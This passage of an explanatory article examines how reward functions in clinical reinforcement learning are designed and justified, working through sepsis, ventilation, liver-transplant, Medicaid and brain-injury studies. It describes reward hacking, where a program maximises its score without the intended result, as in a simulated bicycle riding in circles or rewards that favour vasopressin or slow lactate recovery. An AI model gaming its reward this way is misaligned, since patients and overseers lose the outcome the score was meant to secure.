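# How reward functions for clinical reinforcement learning are justified and validated

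## What a clinical reward function is and what it takes to justify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by maximising a numerical score. In medicine, these are treatment decisions, such as how much fluid to give, when to take a patient off a ventilator, or whether to add a second drug. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step or outcome of a patient's care. Much of the clinical research concerns intensive care, where monitors and laboratory tests record a patient's condition hour by hour. Researchers have also applied the method to cancer, diabetes and phone messages that encourage people to exercise or take their medicines.

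In medicine, somebody has to write the reward function, whereas the rules of a game such as Go already define the score. The program then learns to pursue whatever the function rewards. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of clinical reinforcement learning, counts reward design among the most ethically and technically sensitive parts of the field. Justifying a reward function means giving reasons why its numbers, rather than others, represent good care.

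### One patient in intensive care

In septic shock, the body's response to an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors give patients norepinephrine to raise it and may later add a second drug, vasopressin, but trials give little guidance on when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on the records of 3,608 such patients to find a rule for the timing.

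The *state* is a description of the patient at one moment. In OVISS it included 14 measurements, such as vital signs, laboratory results and whether the patient was on a ventilator, and was updated hourly for up to 120 hours. The *action* is the choice made in that hour, which in OVISS was whether to start vasopressin. The *reward* is the number assigned after the action. In OVISS it combined death in hospital with blood pressure, the norepinephrine dose, serum lactate (which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen) and the SOFA score, a 0 to 24 scale of organ failure on which higher is worse. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, liken it to a clinical protocol that can use more detail about the individual patient.

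The program doesn't chase the next hour's reward alone. It looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly rewards lose value the later they arrive. OVISS used 0.99, so with hourly steps a reward a day away keeps about 79% of its value. At 0.90 it would keep about 8%.

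Learning by trial and error could kill patients, so most clinical reinforcement learning is *offline*, meaning the program learns only from records of past care. The learned policy is hard to evaluate because it would often have treated those patients differently, and the records can't show what would have happened if it had.

*Off-policy evaluation* methods estimate a new policy's average return from records of past care. One common version, importance sampling, reweights those records. Suppose clinicians started vasopressin in a given state one time in four, and the new policy always would. A record in which they started it then gets a ratio of four, and a record in which they didn't gets zero. Multiplying these ratios across every hour of a stay gives each patient a weight, and the weighted average of the patients' returns is the estimate. It depends on the records containing enough decisions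 like the new policy's and capturing the clinicians' reasons for them.

This method measures performance in reward points, and the OVISS rule outscored the clinicians by 31 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52) in the validation data. The researchers built the scale for those points. If the scale is wrong, a better estimator only measures the wrong thing more precisely. Zhao (2026) argues more generally in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a good score on a historical dataset is not evidence that a policy will improve care.

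### Why medicine has no ready-made score

Survival seems the obvious choice of reward, and its problems are mostly statistical. A patient dies at most once, usually long after the decisions that contributed to the death. Death is also rare in many areas of medicine, though not in septic shock, where between 28% and 44% of the patients in the OVISS datasets died in hospital. Even there, 3,608 patients provide only 3,608 outcomes, and the program has to divide the credit or blame for them among as many as 433,000 hourly decisions.

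Laboratory values and vital signs have the opposite problem. They are available throughout the day, but they don't matter for their own sake, and the right target is often unclear. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) wanted to reward good oxygenation and carbon dioxide clearance in ventilated COVID-19 patients. They found that medicine had no well-defined targets for either, so they mainly rewarded changes between measurements. They also wanted to reward quality of life, but they lacked enough data from after discharge and used length of stay as a proxy.

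Zhao points out that a reward based on length of stay can encourage discharging patients too soon. Such conflicts are common. Taking a patient off the ventilator early reduces their time on the machine but risks having to reinsert the tube, and Liu and colleagues note that weaning too early and weaning too late are both associated with higher mortality. The clinical literature may not settle how to weigh these trade-offs. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, a 2018 sepsis study, reports relatively little clinical literature on what sepsis treatment should optimise. The researchers followed their clinical colleagues' advice and penalised the predicted odds of death at each step.

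Researchers use three broad designs. A *terminal reward* arrives once, at the end of an episode of care. One glucose-control study that Liu and colleagues review used +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not; a study of drug prescribing used +15 and −15. An *intermediate reward* arrives during care, for a change in some measurement such as a falling SOFA score. A *composite reward* is a weighted sum of several outcomes or signals, and often combines terminal and intermediate rewards. *medR* (2026), a study of automated reward design, uses all three as baselines and treats the combination as the state of the art in hand-built rewards.

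### Weights fix an exchange rate

When a terminal reward is the only term in a reward function, its size is arbitrary, since changing it from ±100 to ±15 doesn't change how policies rank. Once a second term is added, the relative sizes of the terms can affect the ranking.

Suppose survival earns +100, death −100, and each day on a ventilator −1. Ignore discounting for the moment. If a patient survives with probability p and spends d days on the ventilator, the expected return is

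100p − 100(1 − p) − d = 200p − 100 − d

Avoiding one ventilator day adds 1, and so does raising p by 0.005, because 200 × 0.005 = 1. Under this reward, a day off the ventilator is therefore worth half a percentage point of survival, which is the reward's *implied exchange rate*. In general, the rate is the weight on the second outcome divided by the difference between the values of survival and death.

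A policy that saves 1,000 patients one ventilator day each but causes four additional deaths gains 1,000 points and loses 800, so the reward function favors it. With five deaths, it would break even. That trade may or may not be defensible, but whoever chose −1 per day made it, very possibly without doing the arithmetic. With ±15 for survival and death and the same −1 per day, one ventilator day would be worth 3.3 percentage points of survival rather than 0.5.

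The OVISS weights allow the same calculation. According to Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, the reward included −20 for death and +1 for a decrease in norepinephrine dose. If survival scores zero, one decrease offsets a five-percentage-point increase in the risk of death, and twenty decreases offset the penalty for one death. Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards of this kind can accumulate hourly until they outweigh the penalty for dying.

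Discounting also changes the rate, and here the discount factor does as much as any weight to determine how much a death counts. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 20 at hour 120 counts for only about 6 in the first hour. At γ = 0.95, it counts for less than 0.05, so a late death has almost no weight. Murray and colleagues describe the whole range that OVISS tested, 0.90 to 0.99, as strongly long-term, which is hard to reconcile with hourly steps.

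These choices changed the results. With the original weights, care that matched the OVISS rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The association was no longer statistically significant with equal weights on every component, and it also weakened at γ = 0.95 (0.91, 0.79 to 1.11). Roggeveen and colleagues tested for the same sensitivity on a larger scale by training models under six different weightings of intermediate against terminal reward, then scoring each policy under the weightings it had not been trained on. Of 17,182 policies that had looked good at first, 44% did poorly under the other weightings. Zhao argues that when small changes in the reward produce qualitatively different policies, there is a problem with the reward's specification, and researchers should not select one of those policies as the best.

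Because the reward function adds its terms together, enough reward from other terms can offset the penalty for a forbidden action, however large that penalty is. Zhao therefore recommends against relying on large negative rewards alone to enforce hard clinical exclusions.

### Three questions about any reward

Arguments about reward functions tend to run together three separate questions, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence on another.

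Whether a reward function contains the right outcomes, in the right proportions, is a value judgement. For example, how heavily a day on a ventilator should weigh against survival depends on what patients and others care about. Hospital records cannot settle this, though they can show what a given weighting would lead to.

Whether the reward function measures those outcomes accurately is an empirical question. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish disputes over values from disputes over measurement, and object to debating values in the mathematical language of measurement, which the people affected can't easily follow. Their medical example is a family of models that choose patients for extra support, with the stated aim of finding those with the greatest care needs. Someone could fully accept that aim and still object that many of the models measured need by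 care costs, which reflect access to care as well as illness. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

Justifying a clinical reward function involves asking whether maximising it produces good care. A measurement may track recovery under ordinary care but stop tracking it once a program starts selecting treatments for their effect on that measurement. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

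The reward function in OVISS partly rewards giving vasopressin, because it rewards lowering the norepinephrine dose. A falling dose is normally a good sign, since a recovering patient needs less of the drug. But vasopressin also raises blood pressure, so giving it lets doctors reduce norepinephrine whether or not the patient is getting better. Murray and colleagues cite trials and meta-analyses in which drugs of this type reduced the need for norepinephrine-like drugs, while the evidence of a survival benefit stayed weak (relative risk of death 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas their doctors started it in 31%. This doesn't prove that the rule exploited the flaw in the reward, and its estimated advantage also held for the mortality component alone. But the norepinephrine term can't count as independent evidence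 that the rule is good.

### Face validity and criterion validity

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology, education and political science, has names for the kinds of support a measure can have. Two of these kinds matter most for clinical rewards.

*Face validity* is the judgement, made without further testing, that a measure looks sensible to people who know the subject. Jacobs and Wallach call it a "sniff test". They consider it necessary, because a measure that looks absurd is unlikely to be sound in other ways, but too subjective to stand alone. A clinician can see at a glance that death should score below survival and that a rising SOFA score should be penalized. Inspection is therefore good at catching a wrong sign or a missing outcome, but nobody can tell by looking whether the penalty for death should be 20 or 200. Murray and colleagues similarly find the OVISS weights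 clinically intuitive but empirically uncalibrated.

*Criterion validity* is agreement between a measure and an independent outcome that people already accept as important. A reward function would have it if patients whose care earned more reward went on to do better on an outcome outside the reward, such as being able to live at home six months later. Jacobs and Wallach describe a closely related property, predictive validity, and insist that the predicted outcome must not already be part of the measure.

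That condition is easy to break. In the glucose study with the ±100 reward, the researchers plotted the values their program had learned against mortality and found that the highest values went with the lowest death rates. Since the reward was based only on survival, this showed that the program had learned what it was trained to learn, but not that survival at 90 days was the right goal. An independent check would have needed data on survivors' later physical and mental health, which OVISS didn't have.

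Developers and evaluators can look to several sources to justify a reward function. They can rely on clinical plausibility, as with the AI Clinician, a 2018 system for dosing fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis. They can also reward intermediate signs of recovery and argue that these lead to the outcomes people want. Expert elicitation addresses the value judgement directly, through structured questioning of clinicians, patients or others about what outcomes are worth. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from clinicians' past decisions, assuming that those decisions roughly maximise it. Some outcome definitions already have institutional backing. Drug regulators have determined which endpoints may stand in for patient benefit, and payers such as Medicare have specified which health targets they will pay for.

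## Rewards chosen by researchers because they look clinically sensible

The people building a clinical reinforcement learning system usually propose its reward function themselves. They pick outcomes that a doctor would recognise as good or bad, assign numbers to them, and justify their choices by citing earlier studies, treatment protocols or the advice of clinical colleagues. Readers accept the reward if it looks reasonable. Liu and colleagues reviewed 21 critical-care studies from 2010 to 2019 and found that most of the researchers set their rewards in advance, guided by clinical practice and protocols. Only two learned a reward from data.

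One of the 21 was a ventilator study by Prasad and colleagues, who wanted a rule for when to take patients off the machine. They followed a protocol from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Their reward penalised every extra hour on the ventilator and gave points for weaning if the patient's vital signs and laboratory results then stayed steady. Such a protocol is good evidence of what clinicians look at, but clinicians write protocols as instructions, so it can't show how many points to deduct for each extra hour.

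### The AI Clinician and its critics

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example, the AI Clinician. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to define 25 possible treatments. The program chose one treatment every four hours for up to three days. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals.

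The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, the same values as in the earlier glucose-control study. Because the reward has only one term, the researchers did not have to decide how much weight to give different outcomes, and they only had to justify 90-day survival as the goal. The reward gives the same +100 for a survivor who goes back to work and one who never leaves a nursing home.

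Off-policy evaluation on the test records gave the clinicians' care a median value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's policy 84.5. Ignoring discounting, a value V means a death rate of (100 − V)/200, so the death rates would be very roughly 22% and 8%. That would be an extraordinary improvement, given that, according to the same article, all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

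Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected to the reward and to much else. A better reward would resolve only some of their objections.

They object that the reward ignores what the drugs do. Fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure over a short period and don't treat the underlying cause of sepsis, yet the program received no reward for correcting blood pressure. Without intermediate rewards, they argue, the program can't learn how dosing relates to blood pressure. It may also learn harmful dosing, such as giving vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is normal.

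Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that nobody knows which blood pressure is best for a given patient. Aiming for better readings can also do harm, as when doctors give too much fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output and damage the patient's organs in the longer run. They based the reward on 90-day survival "as this is what matters to patients".

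The point about targets is good, but the evidence for it is uneven. The reply cites blood-pressure trials to show that pursuing short-term targets can worsen survival, but a few sentences earlier it reports that trials found no difference in mortality between such targets. It also gives no evidence from patients for its claim about them. Survival surely matters to most patients, but making it the only term in the reward assumes that nothing else does. Adding changes in the SOFA score to the reward is one attempt to keep the long-term goal while giving the program feedback along the way.

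Other faults come from the data. Jeter and colleagues' second explanation for why the program recommends vasopressors at normal blood pressure is that each patient's record is summarized in four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's pressure can collapse and then recover after a dose of vasopressor. The summary may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug, and the program could learn to copy that treatment. Adding a blood pressure term to the reward wouldn't correct the summary. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour blocks are coarse.

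The most worrying result in the evaluation is that, by the developers' own figures, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the clinicians' care in most of the 500 models they built. Komorowski and colleagues explain that importance sampling can score a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and those are the healthiest ones. They deny that the same bias inflates the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That shows the AI Clinician is not a no-drug policy, but it doesn't show that the patients whose care happened to match its advice were as sick as the rest.

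Such estimates are generally hard to interpret when a learned policy differs greatly from the recorded care. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* (Melehy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites *Evaluating reinforcement learning algorithms in observational health settings* (Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) on this point.

A policy can also go wrong because the underlying model of patients is wrong, which changing the reward would not fix. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) revisited recent work on sepsis treatment and had clinicians compare simulated patient trajectories with the real hospital course. The model was biased towards discharge and predicted that patients would go home without ever coming off vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. It also favoured high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients in the data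 had received them.

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their system, the AI Clinician, was nowhere near ready for use on patients. But other researchers quickly used it as a template, and Komorowski and colleagues counted well over a dozen preprints that used their sepsis dataset within months of publication. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, called the AI Clinician the most prominent example of its approach and built on it.

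### Deaths in hospital or deaths within 90 days

A reward for survival depends on how long patients are followed. The AI Clinician's reward used deaths within 90 days, whereas OVISS used deaths in hospital. In the AI Clinician's development data, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% had died by day 90. About 1,300 of the 17,083 admissions would therefore get +100 if only hospital deaths counted, but −100 if deaths within 90 days counted.

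A reward based on hospital deaths scores a policy only on what happens before discharge. Hospitals nearly always know whether a patient died during the stay, and the death comes fairly soon after the treatment decisions. But hospitals decide when to discharge patients, and a patient who moves to a hospice and dies there two days later counts as a survivor. A treatment that only gets dying patients discharged before they die would therefore score as well as one that saves them.

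A 90-day window tracks deaths over the same length of time for every patient, wherever they are. The longer window also captures slow harm, such as organ damage from too much fluid that kills a patient after they go home. However, the reward for three days of dosing then depends on three months of events. Liu and colleagues list this among the AI Clinician's limitations, since factors outside intensive care affect 90-day mortality and the study did not account for them.

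Some of those factors only add noise. The number of patients needed to detect a given difference in death rates grows with p(1 − p), where p is the death rate. In the AI Clinician's data, p(1 − p) is 0.100 for hospital deaths and 0.153 for 90-day deaths. If the later deaths are unrelated to early dosing, a study using 90-day deaths needs about 50% more patients to detect the same effect than one using hospital deaths.

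Bias is a more serious problem than noise. If doctors give frail patients smaller doses, and frail patients also die more often after discharge, a program with no measure of frailty may wrongly attribute the deaths to the small doses. Hospital mortality has this problem too, but the bias can be larger over a longer window.

Survival at 90 days reflects the purpose of treatment better than survival to hospital discharge, but hospital deaths are easier to measure. The AI Clinician was trained on 90-day mortality and tested on hospital mortality because the 128-hospital test database had no 90-day data. Training a policy on each outcome and counting the states in which the recommended dose differs would show how much the choice matters.

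### Matching livers to patients

Melehy and colleagues faced a harder design problem because their reward needed several terms. They used US registry records of 43,595 people waiting for a liver transplant. At each step, their program decided whether to transplant the organ on offer, keep the patient waiting, or take the patient off the list. The steps followed the patient's MELD score, which combines four blood tests and sets transplant priority in the United States, with higher scores for sicker patients.

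The reward for waiting starts from the change in that score:

(MELD now − MELD next) × min(MELD next, 24) / 24

The researchers scaled by 24 because it was the median score in their data. They then added fixed amounts for particular events.

| Decision and result | Points |
|---|---|
| Wait, when the organ on offer went to someone else and failed | +1 |
| Wait, when the organ on offer went unused | +0.25 |
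| Remove from the list because the patient recovered | +1 |
| Remove from the list because the patient died or became too sick | −1 |
| Transplant, and the graft works for a year | +1 |
| Transplant, and the graft fails or the patient dies within a year | −4 |

The researchers justify the design by saying that they followed "best practices and exemplars" from earlier health-care studies. They cite five, including the AI Clinician and studies of ventilation, type 2 diabetes and low blood pressure. These precedents support awarding points for both the final outcome and changes along the way, but they can't justify the specific point values. The AI Clinician's reward has a single term, so it has no ratio between terms to borrow, and the researchers say that nobody had applied offline reinforcement learning to liver matching before.

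The researchers justify the largest penalty, for a failed graft, with an argument of their own. Such a failure means the loss of "at least two lives", they argue, because the organ could have gone to another patient, so this supports a penalty at least twice the one for a death on the waiting list. They tried −2, −4 and −8, and kept −4.

Few transplant surgeons could say whether a failure penalty of −2, −4 or −8 is right, but they could probably judge the highest failure risk at which each penalty still favours transplant over waiting. If a successful transplant scores 1, a failed one −4 and waiting 0, a transplant that fails with probability q has an expected reward of (1 − q) − 4q, or 1 − 5q, which is positive only if q is below 20%. The cut-off would be 33% with a penalty of −2 and 11% with −8. In the registry, about 7% of transplants failed within a year.

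The researchers searched 48 combinations of weights, but the penalty for dying on the waiting list was −1 in all of them. They then selected models by how many failed grafts each avoided and how many successful ones it kept, while holding down the total number of transplants. They therefore judged how to trade these goals against each other when reading the results rather than when setting the weights.

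The change in MELD also had no adjustable weight, and it may be the largest term. As printed, the formula subtracts 4 points when a patient's score rises from 30 to 34, which equals the penalty for a failed graft and is four times the penalty for a death on the list. A patient whose score rises from 24 to 34 and who then dies waiting accumulates −10 for the rise and −1 for the death. The scaling also means that a patient whose score goes from 16 to 20 and back to 16 loses 3.33 points and regains only 2.67. Each term has a sensible sign, so these effects are hard to notice without calculating the values.

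The points for turning down organs have a different weakness. An organ that failed in one patient might have suited another, since the article attributes early failures partly to the match between donor and recipient. The registry also doesn't record declined offers, so the researchers assumed that each wait was a refusal and picked a donor of the right blood type at random from around that date. Some of the points may therefore reward refusals that never happened.

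In held-out records, the program avoided 73% of the pairings that had failed, kept 93% of the patients with successful transplants on course for one, and found possible organs for 47% of those who had died or become too sick while waiting. The reward already includes those outcomes, so the figures mainly show that the program learned the reward. The program also assigned 6,927 transplants, although only 5,334 patients had actually received one, because it could give the same organ to several people. The two-lives argument depended on organs being scarce, but the −4 penalty did not make them scarce in the simulation. A second simulation used each organ only once, but its supply was still more generous than in reality.

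### A bonus for agreeing with the designers

Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers teams that help patients with a mixture of medical and social problems. Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, trained a program to suggest the team's next step, using records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington. It picked one of nine options, which included help with housing, food, mental health or substance use, and watchful waiting. The reward had these parts:

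- a penalty for acute care events, meaning emergency department visits and hospital stays
- points in proportion to any fall in the patient's calculated risk score
- a bonus for avoiding acute events, scaled by the patient's risk beforehand
- a bonus when the chosen intervention matched the patient's primary risk domain
- penalties for breaking safety constraints, alongside a separate filter that blocked some options outright

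The article describes the reward without giving its weights, so a reader can't work out how much each outcome counts relative to the others. An avoided visit does count twice, because it avoids a penalty and also earns a bonus. The bonus depends on prior risk, so preventing a visit is worth more in some patients than in others. That may be defensible, but it means the scaling factor includes a decision about whose hospital visits matter more.

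The matching bonus rewards the program for agreeing with the designers' rule, regardless of what happens to the patient. Suppose the rule classes someone's main problem as medical and the program recommends support for a chronic condition. The program receives the bonus even if the patient is hospitalized the next day.

Let m be the bonus for choosing the matching intervention, and c the difference in points between having an acute event and not having one. Other things being equal, the program will choose the matching intervention unless another option lowers the chance of an event by more than m/c relative to it. With m = 1 and c = 10, that threshold is ten percentage points. If housing help would cut the risk by eight percentage points more than the matching intervention, the program will still choose the matching intervention, and the patient will do worse on the study's main outcome.

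One reasonable defence of the bonus is that the training set had only 2,222 people for nine options, so a nudge towards the obvious choice may prevent strange recommendations where data are sparse. But the bonus then acts as a prior belief about what works. Researchers need evidence that the rule is right, and the bonus should shrink as data accumulate instead of staying fixed.

The bonus also complicates any claim that the recommendations look clinically appropriate. The program recommended support for chronic conditions 54% of the time, compared with 36% in ordinary practice, and mental health support 4% of the time, compared with 34%. Basu and colleagues attribute the differences to patterns the program learned. Some of the shift could equally come from the bonus, and retraining the program without it would show how much. In their chart reviews, they credit the program with linking food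 insecurity to chronic disease and recommending food support, but it recommended food assistance only 1% of the time, compared with 9% for care teams.

The researchers judged the policy by acute events, so the bonus did not count towards the final score. They estimated an event rate of 46% under the policy, compared with 58% under usual care (95% confidence interval for the difference, 2.2 to 21.8 percentage points). The estimate comes from a model of how patients would have responded, and the researchers call for a randomised trial.

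### How far plausibility goes

Reading a reward function for face validity is still worthwhile because it can expose omissions and wrong signs, and because it lets people outside the project raise specific objections. The AI Clinician's reward fits in one sentence, and within months Jeter and colleagues could say exactly what they thought was missing from it. People can criticize the matching bonus only because its designers described it.

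Plausibility is a weaker guide to the size of the weights, as the MELD term shows, and to the behaviour that results when a program maximises the total, because experts may disagree about whether that behaviour is a fault. Jeter and colleagues thought that giving vasopressors at normal blood pressure was likely to be harmful. Komorowski and colleagues replied that doctors may be starting the drugs too late, and cited a randomised trial in which earlier use improved control of shock. They also argued that a program like theirs may find new or rare treatment patterns. If so, researchers can't tell from plausibility whether an odd-looking recommendation is a discovery or a mistake.

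Precedent is weak support for a reward function, because each new study that cites it makes the reward look more established, even if nobody has tested it since.

In the 2025 position paper *Reward the Reward Designer*, Sumana Basu (not the Sanjay Basu of the Medicaid study), Romero-Soriano and Precup attribute the problem to how the field treats reward design. They argue that reward engineering, more than algorithms, is the bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to clinical data recorded over time. They want researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs, and to get credit for them as research contributions. Researchers could start publishing their designs now, including the weights, the trade-offs between outcomes that those weights imply, and the alternatives they tried. Benchmarking is harder because it ranks rewards against a standard of good care, and someone would have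 to defend that standard too.

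## Adding intermediate signs of recovery to the final outcome

A reward that arrives only at the end of a hospital stay is hard to learn from, because most of these programs work backwards from it. They estimate the value of each state from the next reward and the value of the state that follows:

value now = next reward + γ × value of the next state

If the only reward is for survival, every step before the final outcome earns zero. At first, only the last state before death or discharge has an informative value, and the program has to carry that information back one step at a time, adding some error at each step. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), survival-only rewards are simpler and less prone to misspecification than SOFA-based ones, but they make learning less efficient and off-policy estimates more variable.

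Intermediate rewards give the program feedback sooner than the final outcome does. If a patient's SOFA score falls within hours of a change in dose, the program can use that fall as feedback on the dose. But it may then learn to increase its intermediate rewards at the expense of the outcome. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The program earned extra points for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the points repeatedly without reaching the goal.

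### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out how to add such points safely in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, starts with a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the patient moves from state s to state s′, the program receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

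F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under certain conditions, adding intermediate rewards does not change which policy maximises the total reward, even if the potential used to calculate them is a poor guide to the patient's health.

Adding up three steps, with the usual discounting, shows why:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, the term for each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. Treatment cannot change the first state, so Φ(first state) is the same for every policy.

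The last state does depend on treatment. In a process that never ends, this does not matter because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. But hospital stays end, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the leftover term then biases the result. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, whether at death, discharge or a cut-off in the records.

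Giving every ending the same non-zero potential can still favor some episode lengths over others. Suppose every episode ends at a potential of −3 and γ is 0.99. The leftover term subtracts 2.8 points after 6 steps but only 2.1 after 36, so the program gains 0.7 points by prolonging the episode. Setting the final potential to zero removes this effect.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, unless the designers know more about how the process behaves.

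### SOFA scores after a brain injury

*Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, developed and tested on records of 2,745 intensive-care patients, that picks target ranges for temperature and mean arterial pressure (average blood pressure) every two hours for up to 72 hours. The reward at each step is −0.3 × (next SOFA − current SOFA), and the terminal reward is +50 if the patient is alive at 28 days and −50 if not.

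Without discounting, a six-point fall in SOFA adds 1.8 points to the reward. Survival and death are 100 points apart, so the fall is worth as much as a 1.8-percentage-point increase in the probability of survival. Even a fall from 24 to 0 would add only 7.2 points, so survival dominates this reward.

The SOFA term is close to potential-based shaping with Φ = −0.3 × SOFA, but Zhang and colleagues didn't set the potential to zero at the end. Had they done so, the last step would have added 0.3 points for each SOFA point the patient still had. Two patients who both start at a SOFA of 10 show the effect, again without discounting:

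| Course of illness | Points for SOFA changes | Correction at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA falls to 4, patient survives | +1.8 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| SOFA rises to 20, patient dies | −3.0 | +6.0 | +3.0 |

Awarding six points at the moment of death makes the SOFA points neutral, because only the ±50 then separates the two patients. Without this correction, the SOFA points add another 4.8 to the gap between them. However, the award would look perverse to a clinician and would probably fail a check for face validity.

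Discounting adds two smaller effects. The study used γ = 0.99 but left it out of the SOFA term, which amounts to an extra penalty of 0.003 per SOFA point at every step. A patient who stays at a SOFA score of 10 for all 72 hours loses about 0.9 in reward, half the reward for a six-point fall. Discounting also reduces a survival reward 72 hours away to 70% of its value, so a six-point fall in the first two hours is worth about 2.6 percentage points of survival rather than 1.8.

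The same arithmetic casts doubt on the study's main result. Zhang and colleagues estimated an average return of 28.98 for the program and 27.09 for the clinicians. If survival accounted for the whole 1.9-point difference, the program would raise survival by two or three percentage points. They report a gain of 6.9 percentage points, from 81.1% under the clinicians to 88.0% under the program, which they read off a curve relating estimated returns to survival in the records. The reward's own scale doesn't support a gain that large. The confidence interval for the clinicians' return, 24.6 to 29.6, also includes the program's estimate.

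SOFA has another weakness as a sign of recovery. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose. Starting a vasopressor can therefore raise the score immediately without the patient getting any sicker. In the brain-injury study, doctors might need the drug to reach the blood pressure the program chose. The reward would then deduct points for the treatment and not restore them if the drug was still running at the end. The norepinephrine term in OVISS had the same problem.

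### An early sepsis reward

An older design departs further from the theorem. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a program to dose fluids and vasopressors in four-hour steps. Its terminal reward was +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. At every earlier step the reward was the sum of three terms:

- −0.025 if SOFA stayed the same and was above zero
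- −0.125 × (change in SOFA)
- −2 × tanh(change in lactate)

Tanh is roughly linear near zero and flattens out at 1 and −1, so no single change in lactate can add or subtract more than 2 points. Raghu and colleagues capped this reward because the largest lactate changes were far bigger than the average one, and they didn't want intermediate rewards to outweigh the terminal one.

The cap limits each step but not the total. Suppose lactate rises by 1.0 in one step and then falls by 0.5 in each of the next two. It is back where it started, but the points don't cancel:

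−2 tanh(1.0) + 2 tanh(0.5) + 2 tanh(0.5) = −1.52 + 0.92 + 0.92 ≈ +0.33

The rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so that loop earns as much as a 1.1-percentage-point increase in the probability of survival. It takes 12 hours, so a patient could complete six loops in 72 hours. The policy would then earn the equivalent of 6.5 percentage points without the patient getting any better, which is the same flaw as in the bicycle example.

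Doctors can't control lactate that precisely, and nothing in the study shows that the program found such a loop. A more realistic worry is that the program would prefer slow recovery, even though faster recovery is presumably better. If a patient's lactate falls from 10 to 2 millimoles per litre in one step, the reward is about 2 points. If it falls by 1 in each of eight steps, the total reward is 12.2 points, equal to a 41-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival.

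Raghu and colleagues could have kept both the cap and the guarantee by applying a flattening curve to the lactate level itself, using the result as a potential, and setting that potential to zero at the end of the episode.

The smallest term has a similar defect. Raghu and colleagues intended the reward to penalise high SOFA scores, but the penalty is 0.025 whether the score stays at 1 or at 20. The term also favours fluctuating scores over stable ones. A patient who stays at 4 for two steps loses 0.05, while one who goes from 4 to 5 and back loses nothing overall. Neither effect is large, but both come from a term that a clinician would probably have approved on first reading. Seven years later, *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reused the coefficients, citing their paper.

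### Rewards based on the predicted risk of death

Some researchers let a statistical model combine the signs of recovery, so they don't have to weight SOFA and lactate by hand. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to predict a patient's probability of death, p, from the current measurements. They converted p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and rewarded any fall:

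r = (log-odds of death now) − (log-odds of death at the next step)

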